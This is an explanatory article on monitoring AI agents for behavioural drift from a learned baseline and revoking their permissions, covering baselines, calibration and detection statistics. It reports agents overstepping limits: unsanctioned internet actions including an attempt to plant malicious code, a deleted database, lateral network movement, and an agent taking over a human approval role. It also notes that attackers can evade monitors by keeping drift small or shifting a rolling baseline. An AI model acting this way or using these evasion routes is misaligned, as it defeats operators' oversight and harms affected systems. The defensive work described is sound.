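# Revoking an AI agent's authority when its behaviour drifts from a learned baseline

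## What does it mean to revoke an agent's authority because its behaviour has drifted?

Drift-based revocation is a safety control for AI agents, programs that act on other systems without a person approving each step. The operator records how an agent normally behaves, compares new behaviour with that record, and withdraws some or all of the agent's permissions when the difference grows too large. Security teams have long monitored computer networks this way, and engineers use similar monitors to shut down machines before they break. The practice is new for AI agents. In March, Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your frontier transformation* (2026) described blocking agents based on risk signals, but parts of the capability were still in public preview. In September, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* that a comparable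 Google detector was in private preview.

### Agents and their authority

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling software tools over several steps. *TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in agents, defines an agent as a policy, which is a mapping from the history so far to the next action. The history before step $t$ is a list of $t-1$ pairs $(a_i, o_i)$, where $a_i$ is an action, usually a tool call, and $o_i$ is the result. A special action, "finish", ends the task. The calls and results pass between the model and outside software, so an operator can log them without looking inside the model. Because every action depends on the whole history, an agent can go wrong abruptly. One misleading tool response at step 3 can distort every action from step 4 onwards.

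In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs a refund agent that handles customers' complaints. The agent handles 2,000 sessions a day, where a session is one customer's request from start to finish. It makes five tool calls per session, or 10,000 a day. Of those calls, 70% look up orders, 20% issue refunds and 10% send email, so an average session contains 3.5 look-ups, one refund and half an email.

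An agent's authority is the set of permissions, credentials and tools through which it can act on other systems. The refund agent, for example, can move money only because the payment system accepts its credentials. When a human employee signs in, there is usually further evidence of who they are, such as a known laptop, a plausible location or a code from a phone. Microsoft notes that an agent can obtain access tokens, which let it into an organisation's systems, without any of that evidence and without a person in the session. The operator therefore has to rely heavily on what the agent does with the token to judge it.

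An agent may have permission to do something even when doing it is inappropriate. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports on a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. They did not need to escape the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the test, because they could already do more than anyone had intended. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes between what an agent can do, what it has permission to do, and what current evidence justifies letting it do. Revocation reduces the agent's permission when that justification has weakened.

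Revocation can be partial. The retailer might withdraw the refund tool but still let the agent look up orders. A halt stops the agent's work, either by revoking its authority or by ending its process. The choice among these options affects how much damage a wrong decision does.

### From telemetry to response

The control runs as a loop that starts with telemetry, a record of which tools the agent called, with what arguments, what came back and when. From past telemetry the operator computes a baseline, a statistical description of normal behaviour. For the refund agent, a very simple baseline would be the 70/20/10 mix of calls. The system then uses new telemetry to compute a drift score, which measures how far recent behaviour is from the baseline. If refunds make up 32% of calls one afternoon, the score rises. Once it passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm or revokes the agent's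 authority. The envelope is all the behaviour that scores below the threshold, and the agent works without interruption while it stays inside.

Microsoft sells a version of the whole loop in Entra, its identity system. The software establishes a baseline of an agent's normal activity and flags departures from it, for example when an agent tries to access a resource it does not usually use or signs in far more often than before. Entra uses these detections to rate the agent's risk as low, medium or high. A separate component, Conditional Access, checks that rating each time the agent requests a token, and by default it blocks agents at high risk. The rating also takes into account signals other than drift, such as a match with a known attack pattern or a failed attempt to reach a resource the agent has no right to. Microsoft lists all these detections as "offline", meaning they run after sign-in,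 not during it.

*AI agents behaving badly*, from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, recounts how a coding agent at the car-rental software company PocketOS deleted a company database in nine seconds. A detector that read the log a minute later could help limit further losses but couldn't prevent that one. Google's detector also works after the fact. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* explains that the analysis runs outside the agent's workflow to avoid slowing it down. The detector produces findings, each with a severity level and an explanation, which people sort through alongside other security findings.

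An alarm does not itself halt an agent, and in practice a halt may not follow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during an evaluation. Responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was breached weeks later. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* treats detection and enforcement as inseparable because, without a policy that acts on the signal, a compromised agent keeps its access even after the system has flagged it as risky.

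*Recursive Governance* (2026), which proposes a drift monitor for groups of agents, calls crossing the drift threshold necessary but not sufficient for action. The operator chooses the threshold to keep false alarms within a set limit, so some healthy agents will cross it even when everything works as planned. The paper argues that a single cutoff merges the decision to have a person review an agent with the decision to take it offline. In its design, a crossing first raises a soft flag, then a person reads a sample of the agent's recent reasoning, and quarantine comes only at a later stage. Microsoft similarly advises administrators to run the blocking policy in report-only mode and check which agents it would have blocked before switching it on.

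### Unusual, forbidden, or similar to a known attack

Measuring drift is a form of anomaly detection, which flags behaviour for being unusual. Operators have two other common ways to catch a misbehaving agent, and most products combine them.

With fixed rules, someone writes down in advance what the agent must not do. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists several such rules. One detector fires when a program known for hiding data inside innocent-looking files runs, and another fires when a command searches the agent's environment for passwords and private keys. Such rules need no history of the agent, so they work from the first minute, but they miss anything nobody thought to write down. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, add that permission engines such as Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore evaluate each action without reference to earlier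 ones, and so cannot detect a shifting pattern. That objection applies only to rules about single actions. A retailer could write a rule limiting the total refunded in a day, though it would have to know in advance that the total was worth limiting.

A trained classifier instead learns from records of agents at work in which people have labelled the attacks or faults. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a detector to find mistakes such as made-up tool parameters, endless loops and redundant steps. When the detector finds a fault at step $t$, the system halts the agent before step $t+1$, and the agent can go back to the faulty step without restarting the task. Labels are expensive, and a classifier has little basis for recognising an attack that resembles nothing in its training data. The distinction between trained classifiers and anomaly detection is also not always clear. *TraceAegis* checks new activity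 against learned templates of normal behaviour, but *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that TraceAegis needs a labelled template for every scenario.

Pure anomaly detection needs only a record of ordinary work. It can react to an attack that no one has imagined, if the attack changes something the baseline measures. But the operator learns only that the behaviour is rare.

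Rare behaviour is often harmless. In *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) describes Google's example of an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. It produces no error and breaks no explicit policy, but the pattern is unusual enough to flag. A diligent stocktaker and a competitor copying the catalogue could both produce this sequence of calls, so Google passes flagged sessions to a language model, which examines the context. In the same article, a healthcare security leader mentions authorised human users who sign in several times in three months and then stay away for half a year or more. A system that flags long absences will flag these people even though they are doing their jobs.

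Harm can also look ordinary. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of a $4,800 transfer, which is normal, and five consecutive $4,800 transfers to the same destination, which is structuring, the splitting of a large sum to stay under a reporting limit. A baseline that counts transfers might miss this, but one that tracks repeated destinations could catch it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and their agents, describes a harder case. An engineer's agent took over the engineer's role in an approval process that required a second person. The process still formally had a second person, but that person was no longer making the decision. If such an approval leaves the same record as a genuine one, no threshold can distinguish the two.

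### Why behaviour drifts

Drift means any lasting departure from the baseline, harmful or not. The operator often causes it. Shajari lists a new model, prompt, tool, configuration, stored memory or subagent among the changes that can alter how an agent acts. Suppose the retailer switches to a more careful model that looks up each order twice as often. Daily look-ups go from 7,000 to 14,000, and their share of all calls rises from 70% to about 82%, so the drift score jumps even though the agent has, if anything, become safer.

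An agent's behaviour may change because its work has changed. A product recall, for example, would bring the refund agent many more valid claims. *MI9* (2025), a framework for governing agents at run time, handles this by comparing behaviour with a baseline for the same goal, so that a legitimate change of goal does not count as suspicious. The framework also checks an agent's declared goals against its actual behaviour and outside context. Without this check, a hijacked agent could escape scrutiny by declaring a new goal.

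Drift can also come from faults, such as when an agent keeps retrying a failing call. Marín and Chaudhary cite a two-week laboratory exercise in which agents fell into loops that lasted nine days. Drift may also start in a tool that someone else maintains. *MCPShield* (2026) monitors servers that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside software, because a server can behave well at first and gradually change. It has a language model rate the drift from 1 to 5 and tells the model that new web domains or a different number of tools can be benign.

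Outside attackers cause drift when they take control of the agent, for example through prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions planted in a message or web page. Attackers have good reason to keep the change in behaviour small, unlike the retailer's engineers when they update the model, so the most dangerous cause of drift may produce the lowest score.

Finally, an agent can extend its own task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies 56 of its 695 entries as accumulated behavioural drift, in which the agent moves away from its intended role, or from what the user now wants, over repeated interactions. In some of these entries, the agent kept its assigned goal, but its choices served that goal less and less, and this became visible only once the results had accumulated. The taxonomy also describes agents that use permission granted for one purpose to do broader activities.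 The refund agent, for example, might start offering refunds that no customer had requested.

A drift score does not identify which of these factors caused the drift. It can also stay at zero when the agent's authority should be reduced. In Shajari's example, an operator approves a trading agent for a calm market. A severe disruption then removes the grounds for that approval, even though the agent trades exactly as before.

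### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

If every flagged session leads to a halt, each session ends in one of four ways.

| | Detector flags the session | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Session is harmful** | Correct halt ($A$) | Missed detection ($B$) |
| **Session is healthy** | False halt ($C$) | Correct pass ($D$) |

With the letters standing for the number of sessions in each cell, four rates describe how a detector performs:

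- The detection rate, $A/(A+B)$, is the share of harmful sessions that the detector flags.
- The false-alarm rate, $C/(C+D)$, is the share of healthy sessions that it flags.
- The base rate, $(A+B)/(A+B+C+D)$, is the share of all sessions that are in fact harmful.
- Precision, $A/(A+C)$, is the share of flagged sessions that are in fact harmful.

A detector's false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with its precision. When harmful sessions are rare, a detector can have a very low false-alarm rate even though most of the sessions it halts are healthy. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful sessions but also halts more healthy ones.

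The table sorts sessions by harm, whereas a drift detector measures departure from a learned baseline. Microsoft's controls for administrators reflect this difference. "Confirm safe" marks a false positive and tells the system to stop flagging similar activity. "Dismiss risk" also covers what Microsoft calls a benign true positive, where the agent did behave unusually but caused no harm, and the administrator wants similar activity flagged in future. Both are false halts in the table, because the customer is left waiting for a refund either way.

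Of the four counts, false halts are easier to obtain than missed detections, because people tend to complain when their work stops. A missed detection looks like a correct pass until someone notices the damage, so an operator who estimates the detection rate from known incidents will usually overestimate it.

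## How is an agent's normal behaviour learned and kept up to date?

To build a baseline, an operator decides whose behaviour to describe, collects telemetry that looks healthy, turns it into features and fits a statistical model to them. The operator then sets a threshold using healthy sessions held back from the fitting. Most practical problems arise because nobody knows for certain that the original telemetry was healthy, and because the baseline can go out of date whenever someone changes the agent.

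### Call, session, agent or group

The retailer could describe normal behaviour for a single tool call, a session, the refund agent as a whole, or a group of similar agents. The choice affects which anomalies are noticeable. If an attacker uses one session to look up 200 orders, the day's total rises from 10,000 calls to about 10,200 and the share of look-ups goes from 70% to 70.6%, which nobody would notice. But a normal session has five calls, so the attacker's session is an extreme outlier against a per-session baseline.

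Suppose the agent used to average one refund per session and starts paying two. Many normal sessions contain two refunds, so no single session looks odd, but the number of refunds per day doubles from 2,000 to 4,000. Only a baseline for the whole agent would detect this. Microsoft's Entra keeps a baseline for each agent, whereas Google Cloud's detector flags sessions and then examines the tool calls within them.

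Pooling similar agents gives the operator more data, but the shared baseline has to be wide enough for all of them. If 20 refund agents in different countries share a baseline, one agent could take on another's habits without raising its score.

### Collecting telemetry that looks healthy

Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, recommends two to four weeks of data for each agent. It suggests recording how many reasoning steps the agent takes, how often it chooses each tool, how often it hands a task to a person and how often it finishes. Two weeks would give the retailer 28,000 sessions, which is plenty for a table of frequencies, but that period probably wouldn't include Christmas.

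*Recursive Governance* sets conditions on the baseline data instead of setting a learning period. The highest-risk agents need at least 500 recorded runs, and lower tiers need 200 or 50. The runs must cover the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases and known adversarial inputs, so that refusing a malicious request counts as normal. They also can't vary too much, since almost any behaviour would fall within a baseline fitted to erratic runs. People must review at least 10% of the runs and find the reasoning acceptable.

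That review can easily miss rare bad runs. If five of the 500 runs were bad, a random sample of 50 would miss all five about 59% of the time, and any bad runs it missed would become part of the baseline. If an attacker already controls an agent when recording begins, the agent will have a low drift score for as long as it keeps doing the same thing.

### What different features can reveal

A log of tool calls is mostly text, so the operator has to reduce it to numbers. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether an update has changed an agent, computes the share of calls that go to each tool, the number of steps, how deeply calls are nested and the number of distinct reasoning branches. With other features, this gives 20 to 40 numbers per run. In preliminary experiments, these numbers varied in only three to eight independent directions, so adding another feature may provide little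 new information.

Counts and timings are the easiest features to compute, and an operator can compute them without storing customers' messages. They would show the refund agent issuing more refunds, retrying a failed call or slowing down, but not whether a refund was for $40 or $4,000, or whose account received the money.

The order of calls adds information that counts leave out. A refund agent normally looks up an order, issues the refund and emails the customer. An agent that issues the refund before looking up the order makes the same three calls. *TraceAegis* treats this kind of broken sequence as one class of anomaly and calls with inconsistent details as another, such as looking up one customer's order and refunding another's. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which tries to identify the model inside a coding tool, uses the order of actions because two agents can take different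 steps to produce the same correct code.

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, described 111 configurations of coding agents by eight features each, then tried to identify each configuration from its work on a different set of code repositories. They were right 62.6% of the time using four features that describe the mix of actions, and 56.8% using four that describe sequence and checking habits. Using all eight raised accuracy to 85.1%, compared with 0.9% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from configurations having worked on different mixes of tasks. Distinguishing healthy agents from one another is also a different task from distinguishing healthy behaviour from harmful behaviour. Still, the result is a good reason to record both kinds of feature.

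Amounts, recipients and planted instructions appear in the content of arguments and responses. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* combines this content with metadata, all of it observable from outside the model. But content varies a lot in normal work, because every customer writes a different message. It is also sensitive. Google Cloud's detector requires the operator to log prompts and responses, so the monitoring system holds a second copy of whatever customers typed.

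Some operators also record the agent's reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts. *Recursive Governance* gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts approving them for different reasons. Its outputs look stable, but an attacker might be able to exploit the new reasons. The paper's monitor converts each reasoning text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averages the vectors from the healthy runs. The drift score is one minus the cosine of the angle between that average and the average of the latest 100 runs.

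Written reasoning doesn't always match the computation that produced the answer, which is why the paper calls it a proxy. Averaging also hides rare events, since one bad run in 100 contributes only 1% of the recent average. According to *MI9*, some agent frameworks expose planning, goal changes and memory reads to a monitor, while thin wrappers around a model provider's interface mostly expose actions.

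### A separate baseline for each goal

The refund agent's overall 70/20/10 mix of calls may combine different kinds of work. Suppose half of the agent's calls come from delivery queries, where the mix is 90% look-ups and 10% emails, and half from complaints, where it is 50% look-ups, 40% refunds and 10% emails. If a product recall raises the share of calls from complaints to 80%, the overall mix becomes 58/32/10, although the agent handles each query and complaint exactly as before.

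*MI9* avoids this by keeping a separate baseline for each goal. Each baseline records how often each type of event occurs and how often the agent uses each tool while pursuing that goal, along with characteristics of the sequence. In the recall example, the drift score within each goal would stay near zero. However, each baseline has less data behind it, and the monitor needs a reliable way to tell which goal the agent is pursuing.

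For discrete events, such as tool calls, *MI9* measures the difference with Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $P$ be the baseline distribution, $Q$ the recent one and $M = (P+Q)/2$ their average. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

The result is 0 when the distributions match and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ when they have no event in common. Without separate goals, the recall afternoon scores about 0.0098. Whether that is a meaningful difference depends on how many calls were compared. If calls are independent, chance produces an average score of roughly $1/(4n)$ for $n$ calls sorted into three types. For 25 calls, or five sessions, that average is about 0.01, as large as the recall effect. For a full day of 10,000 calls, it is 0.000025, so the recall would be unmistakable.

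Response times and resource use are continuous, so *MI9* applies the Mann-Whitney U test to them. The test compares every recent measurement with every baseline measurement and counts how often the recent one is larger. If nothing has changed, that should happen about half the time. The test works whatever the shape of the distribution, but it can miss a change that makes some responses faster and others slower in equal measure.

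*MI9* compares an agent's behaviour with its baseline over a sliding window of recent activity and adjusts its thresholds to past variability. It treats drift as a risk factor, not a violation. In its example, a trading agent's position sizes drift while its goal stays the same, so the agent gets closer monitoring and a position limit until a person has reviewed it. Its tests used synthetic traces.

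### Setting the threshold on held-back data

Most anomaly detectors output a score and leave people to pick a threshold by judgement, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out. Conformal calibration gives the threshold a statistical meaning. In the version that *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes, the operator splits the healthy data in two, fits the model on one part and scores the other, called the calibration set. The split matters because a model tends to fit its training data better than new data, so a threshold based on the training sessions would be too tight.

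*Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) sets out the calculation. For a new session $x$ with score $A(x)$ and $n$ calibration sessions,

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration sessions scoring at least } A(x)}{n+1}.$$

The system flags the session if $p(x)$ is at or below a chosen level $\alpha$. With 999 calibration sessions and $\alpha = 0.01$, it flags a new session when at most nine of those sessions scored at least as high. With only 50 calibration sessions, the smallest possible value of $p$ is 1/51, or about 2%, so a 1% rule would never flag anything.

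This procedure keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ on average if future healthy sessions are exchangeable with the calibration sessions. Exchangeable roughly means that someone who shuffled the old and new sessions together couldn't tell which were which. A product recall or a new model breaks this condition.

Calibration also has to use the same comparison as the live monitor. The *Recursive Governance* monitor compares the average of 500 baseline runs with the average of the latest 100. Splitting the 500 baseline runs in half and comparing the two averages would understate the random variation in the live comparison, because an average of 250 runs varies less than an average of 100. The variance is proportional to $1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008$ for the split halves and $1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012$ for the live comparison.

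In the paper's simulation, that difference made the shortcut flag about 90% of healthy agents in the top risk tier, where the target was 5%. The simulated vectors have 128 dimensions, and chance differences across that many dimensions largely average out, so healthy scores cluster tightly. Raising them all by half pushes nearly every one past the threshold. Under the paper's remedy, the operator draws one sample of 500 runs and another of 100 at random from the healthy data, allowing repeats, and records the distance between their averages. After 1,000 repetitions, the operator sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of those distances.

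### Agents with little history

The retailer's agent produces 500 sessions in about six hours. An agent that reconciles accounts once a week would need more than nine years to produce as many, and even the 50 runs that *Recursive Governance* requires for low-risk agents would take almost a year. The paper's method avoids this wait by building the baseline from test runs before deployment, and an agent can't run outside development until it has passed these tests. But staff write the test tasks, so the baseline may not cover what real customers ask for.

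*MI9* borrows a baseline from agents with similar goals where it can. Otherwise it starts with conservative thresholds, refines them as data accumulates, and relies on general anomaly detection in the meantime. "Conservative" is ambiguous for a control that can halt work, because it could mean halting more readily or less readily. A new payments agent probably needs tight limits on what it can do, whatever its drift score, because nobody yet knows how to interpret the score.

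A baseline can also be built without any telemetry. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) starts from a written role, such as a customer-support assistant that must never reveal internal systems or share credentials. A language model uses the role to write at least 20 example sentences, some compliant and some in violation. The system converts them to vectors and measures how far each compliant example lies from the centre, adjusting for how much the examples vary in each direction. It sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of those distances, so about one in ten of the invented compliant examples falls outside. This baseline reflects the job description rather than how the agent actually does the job, so it is best treated as a stopgap.

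### Statistics first, then a language model

Google's detector screens all traffic with lightweight statistical checks, then passes the flagged sessions to a language model. Pogorelec's report on the launch describes only these two layers, but Google Cloud's current documentation lists a third, which analyses individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

In Google's inventory example, the number of calls to the listing tool alone would make the session stand out. The language model can also read the user's request and the agent's explanation, but that won't help it tell the stocktaker from the competitor if both wrote the same request.

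Google says the layers balance coverage against cost, but the language model never examines a session that looks statistically ordinary. If the first layer flagged 60% of harmful sessions and the language model correctly confirmed 90% of those, the combined detection rate would be 54%. Even a perfect language model could raise that rate only to 60%.

Google's documentation describes no automatic halt or revocation when the detector reports a finding. In Google Cloud's developer reference, an agent-anomaly record contains a confidence score between 0 and 1, the detectors that fired and links to the relevant activity, but no field for an action taken. Findings come with recommended actions, but Google Cloud's *View security findings* leaves people to fix the problem. An operator who wants Google's findings to revoke authority, as high risk ratings do under Microsoft's default policy, would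 have to add that step.

### How much an update changes an agent

In the earlier example, a more careful model changed the refund agent's mix of calls to about 82/12/6. That shift has a Jensen-Shannon score of 0.0106, slightly higher than the recall afternoon's 0.0098. Real updates can have effects at least this large.

Badertdinov and Golubev analysed 143,209 recorded runs of coding agents. For one comparison, they gave successive models the same 110 programming tasks and the same harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The last two columns below describe the habits of reading a selected range of lines instead of a whole file and running tests with a setting that shortens the output.

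| Model | Tool calls per task | File reads by line range | Test runs with short output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 | 6.9% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.8 | 58.8% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.2 | 61.0% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.6 | 57.7% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 | 53.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2 | 87.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 | 76.4% | 99.4% |

An operator whose baseline tracks only the number of tool calls would notice a move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly halves that number, but would miss a move from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. The second move leaves the number almost unchanged but completely changes how the agent reads files and runs tests.

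Settings affect behaviour as much as versions do. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to extra-high increased its calls per task from 24.2 to 43.4. The harness also affects which tools an agent uses. Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits through a built-in editing tool in a generic harness, but 92% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. These figures come from programming benchmarks, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a refund agent.

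Badertdinov and Golubev tested whether these differences were just random variation between runs by splitting repeated runs of the same configuration into halves. At least one of six workflow measures differed between the halves in 30.5% of splits, but three or more differed in only 0.8%. When they compared different models with nearly equal success rates, three or more differed in 96.7% of pairs. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever any one of several measures changes will therefore flag many unchanged agents.

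Vendors warn customers about some of these changes. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* says that the model calls tools less often and starts fewer subagents than Opus 4.6, which fits the drop in the table. Anthropic's *migration guide* says that Opus 5 reasons before answering by default, whereas Opus 4.8 did so only on request. The same workload can therefore produce more output tokens (the units of text a model generates), so a baseline that counts them would shift on the day of the switch.

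Even one sentence in the prompt can change an agent's behaviour. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) told models to "make 50+ tool calls". The instruction helped push Claude models towards using their tools, but Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls until they reached the number.

Memory is another source of variation in an agent's behaviour. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 looked up its own past records 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 looked them up 6.41 times, although both made similar numbers of calls to the current environment. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories changed how every tested model used its tools. This can happen without a deployment, so a list of software releases won't explain it.

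An agent's behaviour may change only temporarily when its environment changes. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* also tracked the effects of such a change. The average number of tool rounds (each one or more calls and their responses) rose from 10.7 to 12.7 on the first affected task, then fell to 11.2 by the fourth. An operator who rebuilt the baseline on the first day would have recorded the agent's adjustment as its normal behaviour.

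Changes that the operator never hears about are the hardest to handle. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can alter a model's weights, safety policies or serving systems without changing the address that customers' software uses. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible case from an experiment that measured how strongly an evaluator model influenced the preferences of a self-adapting agent. With a dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator, the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that only a silent update could plausibly explain this. It did check the protocol and the model name, but a fault in the experiment's software could also have produced eight exact zeros.

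There is other evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports two tests of ChatGPT-5, carried out two months apart under a single name that the provider can point at newer versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

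### Frozen, rolling and newly approved baselines

A frozen baseline keeps the operator's description of normal behaviour from deployment. It is easy to audit, and slow drift builds up in the anomaly score instead of being absorbed into the baseline. But false alarms become more frequent as legitimate behaviour moves away from the original data. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which sets a fixed threshold for an attack detector, notes that alarms gradually increase when this happens. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. That would be true for an agent whose work keeps changing, but not for one that does the same job with the same model.

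AWS recommends a rolling baseline, which the operator regularly recomputes from recent behaviour. It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. The baseline adapts to gradual change without anyone having to approve it, which is also its main weakness. Suppose the refund agent's refunds rise by one percentage point of all calls each week, from 20% to 32% over 12 weeks, while look-ups fall by the same amount. Each week's behaviour scores less than 0.0001 against the previous week's, but the final week's scores 0.0098 against the original baseline, roughly a hundred times as much. An attacker could shift the baseline this way deliberately.

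Seasonal changes can look like drift under both methods. December looks abnormal against a baseline from October, while a baseline that has rolled through December makes January look abnormal. The retailer could compare this December with last December, but last year's data isn't comparable if the agent has changed models since then. A separate baseline for each goal helps if the season changes only the mix of requests, but not if the agent also handles each request differently, for example because the retailer relaxes its refund rules over Christmas.

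The third option is to approve a new baseline after each deployment. *Recursive Governance* has the strictest version. When the provider releases a new version of an agent's model, the system suspends the agent, discards its baseline and recent data, and revalidates the agent before returning it to work. For a top-tier agent, this requires at least 500 new runs and 50 human reviews. High-risk and medium-risk agents get no exemptions. The system also suspends an agent if its prompt doesn't match the operator's stored fingerprint of the approved prompt.

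An operator can do much of this before switching models. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes replaying past cases with the new model while feeding it the tool outputs originally recorded. Its example uses 50 past investigations and measures how often the old and new models reach the same verdict. The replay makes no live calls, so it costs little and can't damage anything. However, the recordings cover only the calls the old model made. If the new model would have called another tool, the replay has no output to return, so a trial on live or simulated systems is still necessary to learn how many calls the new model makes.

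*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems safely, offers a simple summary of such tests. For a set of test requests, it takes the share on which consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)].$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ selects for request $x$. A difference between versions may be a corrected mistake rather than a fault. Some differences also occur without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an older comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which a single version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. A 7% difference between versions could therefore be noise, so the operator should run the old version twice and check whether the update changed more outcomes than the rerun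 did.

Approving a new baseline after each deployment seems the best default for an agent with valuable authority, because someone then has to decide to change what counts as normal. But this only works when the operator knows about the deployment. Silent updates and accumulated memories would still appear as unexplained drift. The operator could measure total change against the last approved baseline and use a rolling baseline to detect sudden changes. Showing deployments and anomalies on the same dashboard, as AWS advises, helps the operator tell which anomalies a deployment explains.

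### How well security teams say they manage

In a survey by Abnormal AI, which Pogorelec reported in November 2026, nearly half of respondents said their organisations were "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective. Abnormal AI sells security software based on behavioural monitoring, so it benefits if buyers see a gap that such monitoring could fill.

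The answers are also hard to reconcile. About 72% of respondents said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts, such as agents and automated services, than from people. Yet 76% said they kept baselines for people's sign-ins, and only about half said they kept them for agents. The survey relied on these self-assessments and did not test any detectors.

A more basic obstacle is that a security team may not know which baseline to compare an agent's network traffic with. One software company's security chief described an AI agent that was active for just 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The team may have a record of the traffic and still not know which agent produced it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job.

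## How does a detector decide that drift has gone too far?

Even with a good baseline, a detector has to judge an agent from a limited number of calls, and healthy behaviour varies. Suppose the refund agent's mix of look-ups, refunds and emails moves from 70/20/10 to 60/25/15. Over a month the change would be obvious. The retailer wants to know within the hour, without getting an alarm whenever a few unhappy customers arrive together.

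### A threshold on one window

The simplest detector splits the stream of calls into fixed-size windows, scores each window and raises an alarm when a score reaches the threshold. Quality engineers have used this design, which they call a Shewhart chart, since about 1930.

For the refund agent, a convenient score is the share of calls that are not look-ups, which is 30% in the baseline and 40% after the drift. If calls are independent, the share in a window of $n$ calls without drift has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/n}$. That is about 9 percentage points for 25 calls, 4.6 for 100 and 2.3 for 400. A ten-point drift is therefore hard to distinguish from chance over 25 calls and easy to distinguish over 400, but the longer window takes more time to fill.

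Each threshold below produces about one false alarm per 14,000 healthy calls. The delays apply when drift begins at the start of a window.

| Window | Calls other than look-ups that trigger an alarm | Chance that a drifted window triggers it | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 calls | 15 | 3% | 730 calls |
| 100 calls | 42 | 38% | 265 calls |
| 400 calls | 138 | 99% | 405 calls |

The 100-call window works best for this drift. A longer window would be better for a smaller drift and a shorter one for a larger drift, but the operator has to choose the length before knowing how large the drift will be. If the windows overlap and the detector checks after every call, it doesn't have to wait for a new window to fill. The extra checks also make it more likely that random variation will cross the threshold, so the threshold has to be higher. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms*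 describes another variant, a moving average that gives recent calls more weight. The operator then has to choose how quickly the weights fade, which is much the same problem as choosing a window length.

Testing each window separately also misses evidence that builds up across windows. Three successive 100-call windows, each with a combined 41 refunds and emails, would raise no alarm because the limit is 42, even though 123 in 300 calls is about four standard deviations above normal. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) plots a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. The change is too small to see by eye, but an algorithm that accumulates evidence flags it around observation 1,000.

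### Adding up the evidence

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is the standard way to accumulate such evidence. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954. It needs the baseline distribution $p$ and a guess $q$ at what drifted behaviour would look like. Each call $x$ contributes its log-likelihood ratio,

$$s(x) = \ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

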